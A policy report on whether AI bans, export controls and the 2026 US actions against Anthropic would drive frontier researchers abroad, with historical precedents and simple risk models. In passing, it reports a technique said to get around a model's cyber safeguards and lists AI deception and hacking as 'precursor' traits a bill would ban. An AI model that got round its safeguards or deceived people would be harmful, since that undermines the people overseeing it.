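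A few of those who left were important AI researchers. Song-Chun Zhu, who directed a computer-vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, returned to China and became dean of Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Chinese social media users shared an article thanking Donald Trump for sending him back.

### Qian Xuesen

People who worry about losing scientists to China often cite Qian Xuesen. He came to the United States as a student in 1935, earned his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology, and joined the rocket group there that became the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1945 the US military sent him to Germany to question captured rocket engineers, including Wernher von Braun. He applied for American citizenship in 1949.

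The next year the FBI accused him of having belonged to the Communist Party, which he denied, and the government withdrew his security clearance. He could no longer do much of his work, so he decided to go to China. Officials thought he knew too much to be allowed to leave, so they seized his luggage, locked him up for about two weeks and kept him under watch in Los Angeles for five years. The United States let him go in 1955, during talks with China about Americans held there.

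Within about a year, Qian was running China's new missile research academy. China tested a nuclear-armed missile in 1966 and launched a satellite in 1970. Dan Kimball, a former US Secretary of the Navy who had known Qian, called the affair "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

Qian may well have been worth more to China than thousands of ordinary engineers, but it is harder to say how much longer China would have taken to get its missiles without him. The Soviet Union supplied rockets, blueprints and engineers until 1960, and other Chinese scientists had also returned from training abroad. If Qian did bring the programme forward by several years, that would prove that one departure can matter enormously, but not how often this happens.

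Estimating how often departing scientists transform a weapons programme requires knowing about everyone who left, not only Qian, who is famous because of how his story ended. About 5,000 Chinese students and scholars were in the United States when the Communists took power in 1949, and perhaps a thousand or more went home over the next several years. Qian's biography would be the same whether one in ten of them had transformed a weapons programme or only he had. A government that planned around his case alone might treat every departing engineer as a future head of a missile programme, and so drive out more people.

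His case was also unusual in ways that increased the harm. He was a leader in a small field, he was going home, and a state was ready to put him in charge of a national programme with thousands of staff. A frontier researcher who joined a small laboratory in a foreign country might also be a leader in a small field, but would not be going home or taking charge of a national programme.

### The research cuts of 2025 and 2026

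The Trump administration began cutting American science in early 2025. *U.S. scientists are being lured abroad* (Scoles, 2026) reports that the National Science Foundation cancelled about $1 billion in grants in 2025 and the National Institutes of Health more than $1.8 billion. Courts and Congress have blocked or reversed some of the cuts.

Most of the alarming numbers about a brain drain measure what people said they might do. In March 2025, three quarters of the Americans who answered a poll by the journal *Nature* were thinking about moving abroad, but people considering a move had more reason to answer. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) surveyed 916 young biomedical scientists and found that the share likely to stay in the United States had fallen by 21 percentage points from six months earlier. The earlier figure came from the respondents' memories, and people who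 are angry now may overestimate how happy they were then. According to Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026), the team contacted more than 13,000 people, so only about 7 per cent answered.

Another widely quoted figure counts actual departures, but from federal jobs rather than from the country. By early 2026, more than 10,000 people with doctorates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics had lost or left federal employment. Many presumably found work at American companies or universities.

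The best count of people leaving the US covers new physics PhDs. Mulvey (2026), in *More US Trained Physics PhDs are Leaving the US*, used data on where graduates lived the winter after they finished. Among those who weren't US citizens, the share who had left rose from 16 per cent to 29 per cent in a single year, though about seven in ten still stayed. For all new physics PhDs, the rise was the largest in three decades of data. The data don't include reasons for leaving. The report attributes the rise to changes in both funding and visa policy, so it can't be attributed to funding alone.

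In a survey of 1,000 NIH-funded researchers cited by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (2026), 13 per cent said their laboratories had lost people to other countries. This is stronger evidence than an impression but weaker than a count of departures, and it doesn't mean that 13 per cent of researchers left. If a typical laboratory had ten members and each affected laboratory lost one person, 1.3 per cent of staff would have left.

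Nobody knows how many researchers have left the United States, and the Associated Press, in Fortune's *‘I don’t think here is our home anymore’* (2026), concluded that there was no way to quantify the change nationally. It found some who had left, including Halley Froehlich, a marine scientist who moved from California to Helsinki, and Christine Stawitz, who left the federal ocean agency for the University of Birmingham in England. Canada, France, Belgium and Finland have publicised their American recruits. Canada is spending more than $1 billion to attract foreign scientists and bring Canadians home.

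Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) reports that more than a dozen very prominent Chinese scientists had left American posts for top jobs in China by early September 2026. This trend also began before the cuts. A Stanford study cited in the article counted 31 scientists returning to China from overseas in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022.

### Which case is closest to a restriction on AI?

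None of these government actions outlawed a whole field of research. The table shows what the affected people could still do at home and where those who moved tended to go.

| Case | What the government did | Could they continue at home? | Where movers went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cells | Limited federal funding for one kind of work | Yes, with state or private money | Mostly other US states; a few to Britain and Singapore |
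| H-1B caps | Kept out particular workers | Often not, without another visa | Company offices in Canada, India and China |
| China Initiative | Investigated particular people | Yes, with the fear of prosecution | Increasingly China, about two thirds by 2021 |
| Research cuts | Withdrew money from many fields | Yes, if somebody else paid | Canada and Europe, among publicised recruits; China for some Chinese scientists |

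A ban on building advanced AI most resembles the stem-cell policy, because both restrict one kind of work and leave researchers free to do something else. The most important difference is that stem-cell scientists could move to California, whereas a federal AI ban would apply there too. AI companies also pay for their own research, so withholding federal grants would barely affect them, and a government would have to forbid the work to stop it. The small number of stem-cell scientists who emigrated is therefore only weak evidence that few AI researchers would leave under a ban.

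The evidence from visa limits and the China Initiative is much more relevant to rules about who may work on AI. If Washington barred Chinese nationals from frontier laboratories, it would openly exclude the whole group, whereas the China Initiative excluded some people through investigations. More of them would probably leave than left after 2018, and many would probably go to China. An employer with offices in Canada or Britain could keep some of them, as the multinationals Glennon studied did.

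The research cuts are the least relevant precedent for AI, since frontier AI researchers are among the best-paid scientists in the world. Loss of income was a greater worry with former Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s, many of whom went months without pay.

Where scientists went depended heavily on their origins. Those with no family connection to a rival of the United States went overwhelmingly to other American states or to friendly countries, even when they were angry with their own government. Most of those known to have gone to China were of Chinese origin, including Qian. The Gulf states hardly appear in this evidence, although Saudi Arabia was among the countries with permissive stem-cell rules. But American stem-cell scientists could always move to another state or a friendly country, and AI researchers might not have that option if other democracies also passed bans.

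## What happened when the US government restricted AI companies in 2026?

In 2026 the US government twice restricted Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. The Pentagon punished it for refusing to drop two limits on military use, and the Commerce Department later barred foreigners from its two newest models. Neither measure banned AI research, but together they are the closest recent test of how frontier researchers respond to government pressure.

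### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed, relying mostly on undisputed facts. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated surveillance by AI.

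On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the government keep companies that might spy on or sabotage military systems out of defence contracts. He also raised the possibility of declaring Anthropic essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compelling it to supply Claude without the limits.

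Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. OpenAI soon announced its own Pentagon deal and claimed to have secured all the safety terms Anthropic had wanted. Duffy points out in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that OpenAI can enforce those terms only by ending the contract.

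The government had never done this to an American company before. It relied on two laws that Duffy says were both designed for foreign threats, such as the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on March 9, and the courts have disagreed.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its criticism. The Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a danger, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. In Washington, an appeals panel ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the blacklisting reasonable because an overly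 constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.

| Government action | Result so far |
|---|---|
| Designation under a 2018 supply-chain security law | The Washington panel upheld it |
| Designation under a separate defence procurement law | Judge Lin struck it down |
| Trump's ban on use by federal agencies | Judge Lin blocked it |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Judge Lin blocked it |

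On October 13, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear its case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. After Lin's ruling, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal, so the rest of the table could change too.

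Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but its researchers could do the same work in March as in January, with the same colleagues and chips. Staff who agreed with Amodei's refusal may have felt more loyal to the company, and people who object to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance seem unlikely to join a state laboratory in Abu Dhabi.

Some employees of rival companies OpenAI and Google also protested, signing a brief in support of Anthropic in a personal capacity on March 13, according to the Clearinghouse's list of court filings. They could object publicly without quitting their jobs or emigrating.

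### Britain's approach to Anthropic

Within days of the designation, the mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, wrote to Amodei, praising the company's "steadfastness" and proposing a meeting about how London could become "an even more significant location and platform" for it. City AM's *Sadiq Khan invites Anthropic to move to London* presents this as an invitation to relocate, but in the passages it quotes, Khan wanted only to help Anthropic "expand operations further" in London, where it already operated.

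The British government also had proposals for Anthropic to expand its London office and add a second stock listing. Anthropic could have accepted both and remained an American company. In late September it was still based in San Francisco and had not yet sold shares to the public anywhere.

In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, an essay published shortly after Hegseth's announcement, Leicht argues that a public offer to move abroad would have hurt Anthropic. The company could not realistically leave, Leicht writes, because it depends on American data centres that no group of allies could replace in time. It also hoped to be the first big AI company to list its shares, and going first in New York would be worth much more than listing late in London. The Trump administration knows this, so a foreign offer gives Anthropic no bargaining power. If the offer attracts wide coverage, Anthropic must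 either reject it loudly, which spoils the chance of quieter cooperation later, or let the administration portray it as disloyal.

Leicht would prefer allied democracies to discreetly ask American developers what it would take to put a sizeable minority of their computing power and business abroad. The allies would keep Washington informed and present the plan as investment in American companies.

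Khan's request was close to this in substance, but he made it publicly. It is hard to tell whether the publicity harmed Anthropic. Trump and Hegseth had announced their harshest measures before he wrote, and the Commerce Department gave an unrelated reason for its action in June. Leicht's claim that an offer provides no leverage seems too strong when the offer is for less than a full move, because a company that can't relocate can still decide where to put its next few hundred jobs.

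The larger office would matter more to researchers than the listing, because anyone who wanted to leave the United States could transfer there without changing employer, as multinationals' staff did when they couldn't get American visas. But Khan and the British government were trying to attract a company, and neither is known to have made offers to individual researchers.

### The order of June 12

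In early June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos 5, which only selected customers could use because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It now needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", according to *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg article reprinted by News Times. The requirement also covered *deemed exports*, which are releases of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States.

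The order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued the same day, described it as covering "foreign national Anthropic employees". On June 26 Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for "Anthropic's foreign national employees", according to the text of his next letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He would not have needed to do so if the first letter had left them out. Fortune (2026) described the affected staff as non-citizens, which is probably too broad. Export law does not normally treat green card holders as foreign persons, so the order would mainly have affected people on temporary visas and those working abroad.

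Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. Axios traces the order to Amazon, which had warned officials about a way around Fable's safeguards. The administration thought Anthropic had not taken the warning seriously. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. It added that other companies' public models could do the same.

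More than 100 cybersecurity specialists, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to withdraw the order. They said the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at these tasks (ABC News, *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models*, 2026). They also argued that taking away the best defensive tools was dangerous when Chinese models were only months behind. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

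Other laboratories had reason to think they might be restricted next. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had never treated access to a model as an export, and that the same reasoning could apply to many other companies. It also describes how another developer, evidently OpenAI, agreed at the government's request on June 26 to release its new models first to a small group of partners. OpenAI complained, however, that government reviews of this kind were not sustainable.

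Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites reporting by The Information that officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees of American laboratories from frontier models. Companies lobbied against the idea, and it did not appear in the executive order on AI that Trump signed on June 2. Ten days later, Lutnick's letter imposed much the same restriction on one company, reviving fears across the industry of a crackdown on foreign researchers.

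The government lifted the restrictions in two stages. In a letter of June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Its foreign staff were therefore barred from Mythos 5 for 14 days and from Fable 5 for about 18.

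The published terms give little detail. In the June 26 letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, but he did not say what that meant. He kept the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed. On July 1, Zafar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the government had still not explained the controls to the company. Zafar presumably meant the specific evidence, since Lutnick's first letter gave a general reason. Just Security also warns that the settlement applied only to these two models, and that the department could restrict any laboratory's next model in the same way.

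### Should laboratories bar researchers by nationality?

The case for a bar is that staff have access that customers don't. Employees may work with unreleased models that are more capable and less restricted than the public versions, and a few can copy the model weights. Just Security also points to a problem new to AI, which is that an internal model can produce controlled information on request, including information that nobody at the laboratory had written down. An engineer at an aerospace company can leak only the files he has opened, and the company can log which ones those were. Tests of whether a model can help make weapons are especially sensitive, because the tester is trying to get the model to produce controlled information.

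American law has regulated foreign employees' access to sensitive technology for decades. A complete bar on their access would be simpler to apply than individual checks, which are slow and raise problems under California privacy law. It would also protect against staff whose home governments could pressure them.

Just Security counters, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, that a nationality bar would drive talent abroad, above all to China. It cites an estimate that roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. A bar would affect a smaller share, because that figure includes naturalised citizens, green card holders and Americans who studied abroad, but it could still remove a large share of some teams.

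In a brief for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, Simon (2026) calls exclusion by nationality "strategic self-harm". He accepts tighter controls in clearly defined sensitive areas but thinks broad exclusion shrinks American research and speeds up China's efforts to do without the United States.

The Federation of American Scientists similarly argues that a scientist denied a federal grant because of past affiliations still has the idea and now has more reason to look for money elsewhere. A rare unscrupulous scientist might infer that a foreign military would be interested. The argument applies even more strongly to laboratory staff. An engineer who loses access to a new model cannot learn more about it, but still has their existing knowledge and may now have a motive to take it abroad.

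Nationality is also a poor predictor of who will work for a dangerous sponsor. The former National Security Agency staff who joined DarkMatter were Americans, so a bar on foreigners would not have affected them. A general bar seems likely to do more harm than good, but the case for restricting a few roles, such as those with access to raw model weights, is much stronger. Just Security recommends stricter checks for more sensitive roles.

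### Did any researcher leave?

Axios, Defense News and Just Security covered the two episodes, but their accounts mention no researcher who left the United States because of the episodes, threatened to leave, or received an offer from abroad. The omission from Just Security is the most informative, because its article argues that excluding foreigners drives talent away, and an example from the previous few weeks would have supported that argument.

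The lack of reported departures is weak evidence that nobody left. Recruiters make offers privately, and a researcher on a temporary visa has good reason not to discuss one with a reporter. The Emirati general's approach to the Pentagon's software team became public only because some of the people involved talked about it. Reporters covering Anthropic were mostly interested in the lawsuits and the loss of the models, and may not have asked about departures.

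The June order also lasted only 18 days, which is far too short to show much about emigration. Moving abroad usually takes months, because people have to find a job, get a visa, give notice and perhaps move a family. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding on the first day and said it was working to restore access, so its staff had good reason to wait. If two of its foreign researchers took jobs abroad in an ordinary month and the order doubled this rate, about 2.4 would leave over 18 days instead of 1.2. Even with Anthropic's personnel records, nobody could distinguish one extra departure from chance.

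The dispute with the Pentagon has lasted more than nine months, long enough for researchers to move abroad, but it can't show what they would do if their work became illegal.

Any effect of the June order may appear first among people who never worked at Anthropic. A Canadian researcher weighing offers from San Francisco and London now knows that the US government can cut foreign staff off from their own company's models on a Friday evening. If that persuades some researchers to choose London, they will not count as departures from the United States, and the drop in new arrivals could take a year or two to show up in the figures.

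## Would a national ban or pause on advanced AI send researchers abroad?

The best-known argument that a ban or pause would send researchers abroad comes from a 2023 online debate about pausing AI. The participants all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about whether a pause would help. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose assumed that some Western countries would pause while others carried on, and listed the likely consequences. *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reprints the list.

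Belrose expected "a brain drain of the least safety-conscious AI researchers" to laboratories in countries without a pause. Some would be able to work remotely from home. Others would set up illegal laboratories inside the pausing country and train their models on chips abroad to avoid detection. Governments outside the pause would encourage investment and try to take the lead. As they caught up, political pressure to end the pause would grow, and a hasty end could bring the sudden jump in capabilities that many supporters of a pause fear most.

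According to this argument, some of the dangerous work would continue abroad and become more dangerous, because less careful people would do it under less careful governments. For a ban to do more harm than good in this way, the extra danger of the work that continued would have to outweigh the danger of all the work that stopped, but Belrose did not estimate either.

### Why most of the work might stop

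Most researchers would probably stay. In the earlier cases, from stem cells to the China Initiative, far more scientists stayed than left, though none of those policies outlawed a whole field. Some people even favour a ban that would stop their own work. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes two supporters of the Sanders–Casar bill who work at leading developers: Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz thinks the most likely outcome of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Two people are weak evidence of what thousands of their colleagues think, but their support fits Belrose's prediction about who would leave, since people with these views would be among the last to go.

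Researchers who left would probably also get less done, because they would lack chips, colleagues and their old employer's code. Participants in the 2023 debate assumed that the pausing countries would stop exporting advanced chips to countries that refused to join. But the United States lifted its chip restrictions on the UAE in July 2026. A government that banned frontier AI at home but kept selling chips to the UAE would undermine its own ban.

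The third reply is that an international agreement could leave researchers with nowhere to go. David Manheim, who favoured a pause until governments set up a regulator, pointed to successful bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning, and to arms treaties that limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Another participant, Gerald Monroe, thought nuclear weapons showed the opposite, because many countries built them anyway. Manheim later conceded that a full moratorium would be harder to get than he had argued. Belrose thought most such treaties fail and that a successful one would need some degree of global tyranny. Manheim answered that most treaties do some good without working perfectly, and that none so far has led to tyranny.

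Manheim's examples are somewhat easier cases than advanced AI. Industry had substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals, and no army wanted cloned humans, whereas many governments think advanced AI will make them richer and stronger. But an agreement aimed at displacement alone would need only the few countries that have both many advanced chips and an interest in hiring the researchers.

Several critics of the American bill object mainly to the United States acting alone. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has called for a federal AI agency since 2023 and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he opposes a ban that is both permanent and unilateral. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the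 tech industry, don't want a mandatory pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a fair point about voluntary commitments, but it doesn't address the risk of researchers or projects moving abroad.

### Threats to leave as a lobbying tool

Companies have a reason to predict an exodus even if they don't expect one. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote to the California state senator Scott Wiener to oppose his bill SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most expensive models test them for catastrophic risks. OpenAI warned that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Wiener replied that this made no sense, because the bill covered any company doing business in the state, wherever it was based. He added that the industry had predicted the same exodus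 over California's data privacy law, and that it had never happened.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 the following month, saying it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. That makes it hard to tell how much the warnings about departures mattered. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI kept its headquarters in San Francisco.

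In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the European Union if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. The Act became law in 2024, and OpenAI has since opened several offices in the EU.

These cases are a good reason to discount corporate warnings about new paperwork, but a weaker reason to dismiss the argument that a ban would send researchers abroad. Neither law stopped engineers from training frontier models. If that work became a crime, engineers who wanted to continue would have to leave, whether or not their employers had been bluffing.

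### What the Sanders–Casar bill would do

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, as Sanders and Casar introduced it on September 23, 2026, has a temporary part and a permanent part, which forbids building or deploying superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment (Stan, 2026, *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*). It also bans systems with "precursor" traits, even if they fall well short of either definition. These traits include automating AI research, deceiving people, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, and hacking into computers.

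The temporary part would immediately pause work on advanced systems, defined as those trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about twice that many to train GPT-4, released in 2023, so the pause would cover every frontier model. The pause would end once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

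Researchers could still work legally on smaller models that showed none of the forbidden traits, but this alternative to leaving would be uncertain. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the department could change the definition of "advanced" as the technology developed. Reason also notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. An engineer might therefore be prosecuted for ignoring signs that a permitted model was learning to do something forbidden.

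Under the bill, an individual could get up to 20 years in prison or a ten-year ban from the industry. A company could face what the bill's sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which the trade publication MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution. The ban and the dissolution could both backfire. Someone banned from the American AI industry for ten years could find AI work only with a foreign employer. Dissolving a company would leave whole teams looking for work at once, much as the resignations at the Pentagon's software unit did in 2025.

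An American who moved to Abu Dhabi and did all the forbidden work there would probably be beyond the law's reach unless Congress explicitly extended it to people abroad. American courts presume that a federal law applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly says otherwise. The summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders applies the penalties to "any person or entity that attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans, and emigrating to continue the work looks a lot like circumvention, but the Supreme Court has held that general words like "any" are not clear enough to extend a law abroad. The sponsors compare the 20-year maximum to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons, and Congress did write the federal ban on making atomic weapons to cover people inside or outside the United States.

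The bill would be much tougher on people who supported foreign projects from inside the United States. An engineer in California who worked remotely for an Emirati laboratory would still be developing the system on American soil. The bill also forbids funding such a system, so it would cover an investor in New York who paid for the work. The remote work that worried Belrose would therefore be illegal, though enforcing the ban would still require detecting it.

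For projects abroad, the sponsors rely on international agreements, cooperation with allies and export controls. Sanders was more specific about chips in an earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced in the Senate in March. It would put export controls on advanced chips going to any country without laws to protect people from AI's dangers. If strictly enforced, those controls would do more about displacement to the Gulf than the prison sentences would, because they would limit what anyone who moved could build.

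Neither bill is close to becoming law. Cappelletti thought the September bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won the November midterms, and Casar now talks of a "skinny" bill against AI that builds better AI, which he thinks might attract some Republicans. President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight, would have to sign the bill, or Congress would have to override his veto.

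### Slower plans and a treaty

Slowing AI down would give researchers much less reason to leave than banning it. One proposal in the 2023 debate was a "surgical" pause, in which the leading country or company stops just before AI becomes dangerous, and for less time than its lead over its rivals. Dario Amodei of Anthropic set out a newer plan in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It includes outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Staff would keep their jobs and salaries during the wait, which would end before most people could arrange a move abroad. But a short delay prevents less, and if the government blocked a project indefinitely, its staff would be in much the same position as under a ban.

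An international treaty would try to stop researchers from moving restricted work to other countries. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft in November 2025. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. Members would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made violations harder to detect. The research ban matters for displacement because better training methods can make up for a shortage of chips. A researcher who found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computing power could make the limit on operations much less useful.

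Unlike most AI proposals, the draft also covers researchers. Its suggested checks include interviewing people who used to work on forbidden topics, tracking where they live and who employs them, and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. A frontier researcher who moved from San Francisco to Abu Dhabi would then attract attention quickly. But auditors could enter an Emirati laboratory only if the UAE had joined or agreed to admit them. A free country would also have to accept long-term monitoring of people who had broken no law, and some researchers might leave early to avoid it.

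MIRI sees some value in national laws in the meantime. Its comment on a milder American bill, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, calls the bill "a great first step" and argues for international agreements whose members can check on each other. Few politicians are working toward such agreements. Representative Ro Khanna has called for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards, but Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI, Roll Call reports.

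### How much dangerous work would survive?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ban stops all frontier work at home, 10 per cent of the researchers leave, and each is 20 per cent as productive abroad. The work that continues is then 0.10 × 0.20, or 2 per cent of the original amount. If each unit of work were as dangerous abroad as at home, the ban would have removed 98 per cent of the danger. For displacement to cancel that gain, work abroad would have to be 50 times as dangerous per unit.

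If a share *f* of researchers leaves and each is *p* times as productive as before, the break-even figure is 1 ÷ (*f* × *p*).

| Share who leave | Productivity abroad | Former effort that survives | Danger per unit needed to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 0.2% | 500 times |
| 10% | 20% | 2% | 50 times |
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 10 times |
| 30% | 50% | 15% | about 7 times |
| 50% | 80% | 40% | 2.5 times |

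A laboratory with no safety staff and a sponsor in a hurry might well be two or three times as dangerous per unit of work, but 50 times is much harder to believe. So on this simple model, Belrose's conclusion holds only if something like the bottom row happens, where half the workforce leaves and loses hardly any productivity, and no earlier restriction on record had a result like that.

Illegal work at home could matter more than emigration. If a fifth of the work continued in secret and became three times as dangerous, it would pose 60 per cent of the danger that the whole industry posed before. The work abroad would then have to be only 20 times as dangerous to cancel the rest of the reduction in danger. A government worried about displacement might do better to look for hidden laboratories than to monitor researchers leaving the country.

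The model also treats researchers as interchangeable, but those who left might be the best. Suppose the top tenth do half of the important work and all of them leave. Then 50 per cent of the former effort goes abroad. At a fifth of the productivity, that is equivalent to 10 per cent of the former effort, and the break-even figure falls from 50 to 10. The best people would certainly have the most offers, but they would also have the most company shares to lose, and many could afford to wait for the law to change. Ambition might matter more than offers or money, since someone who has spent a career trying to build superintelligence may not want to spend the next ten years improving chatbots.

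Rival programmes are a more serious problem. Suppose the United States does 60 per cent of the world's frontier work and other countries do 40. An American ban removes the 60, and at a survival rate of 2 per cent, displacement puts back 1.2. The other 40 carries on as before, which shrinks the benefit of the ban even though it isn't displacement. If rivals' work were twice as dangerous per unit as American work, they would have to expand by only 75 per cent to cancel the benefit entirely. They might do so if they saw a chance to overtake the United States, even if no American researchers joined them.

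Researchers who joined an existing programme could also contribute more than their own labour. If a ban covered 300 people and 30 of them moved abroad, where they were a fifth as productive as before, they would do the work of six. But if they taught a foreign laboratory's 1,000 staff methods that made them 5 per cent more productive, they would add the equivalent of 50 people. Whether newcomers can do that depends on what the laboratory already knows and how many chips it has.

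The last difficulty is that danger may not rise smoothly with research effort. If the main risk comes from the first system to cross some threshold, such as the ability to improve itself without human help, a ban that leaves some researchers working abroad delays that moment but may not prevent it. Suppose the remaining work would take the former American workforce two years with today's tools. Emigrants supplying 2 per cent of that effort would need 100 years with the same tools. But if better chips and published methods doubled each researcher's output every year, the emigrants would finish in about six years, compared with about 15 months for the full workforce without a ban. If output doubled every two and a half years, the emigrants would need about 12 years.

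A threshold also means that emigrants who never get enough chips to cross it will add nothing to this particular risk, however long they work. If they can get the chips, the ban delays the risk by several years, and its value depends largely on whether governments use that time to negotiate limits that also apply in the emigrants' new country.

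## Could researchers who moved rebuild frontier AI in their new country?

Chips are the hardest thing for emigrating researchers to replace. In the essay on why Europe could not poach Anthropic, Leicht noted that the company had about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming into service on a single 2.2-gigawatt campus. All the public supercomputers in the European Union's EuroHPC programme had about 57,000 AI chips between them.

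A Trainium2 is slower than Nvidia's best chips, but many of Europe's chips are old, so the ratio of about 17 to one is probably a fair guide. The ratio leaves out private data centres in Europe, many of which belong to American cloud companies. Even so, no European government could give a new laboratory anything close to the computing power its staff had left behind. Leicht says the EU's planned AI "gigafactories" will open in 2028 at the earliest.

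### Chips in the UAE

In May 2025 the UAE agreed with the United States to build a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42 is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI and other partners.

Stargate UAE's builders promised the first 200 megawatts for the third quarter of 2026 (The National, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*, 2025) but missed that date. On November 18, the research group Epoch AI still listed no operating capacity. Its *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) projects 200 megawatts in December and the full gigawatt in January 2028. G42's data-centre company has finished the first two buildings and is starting to commission them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

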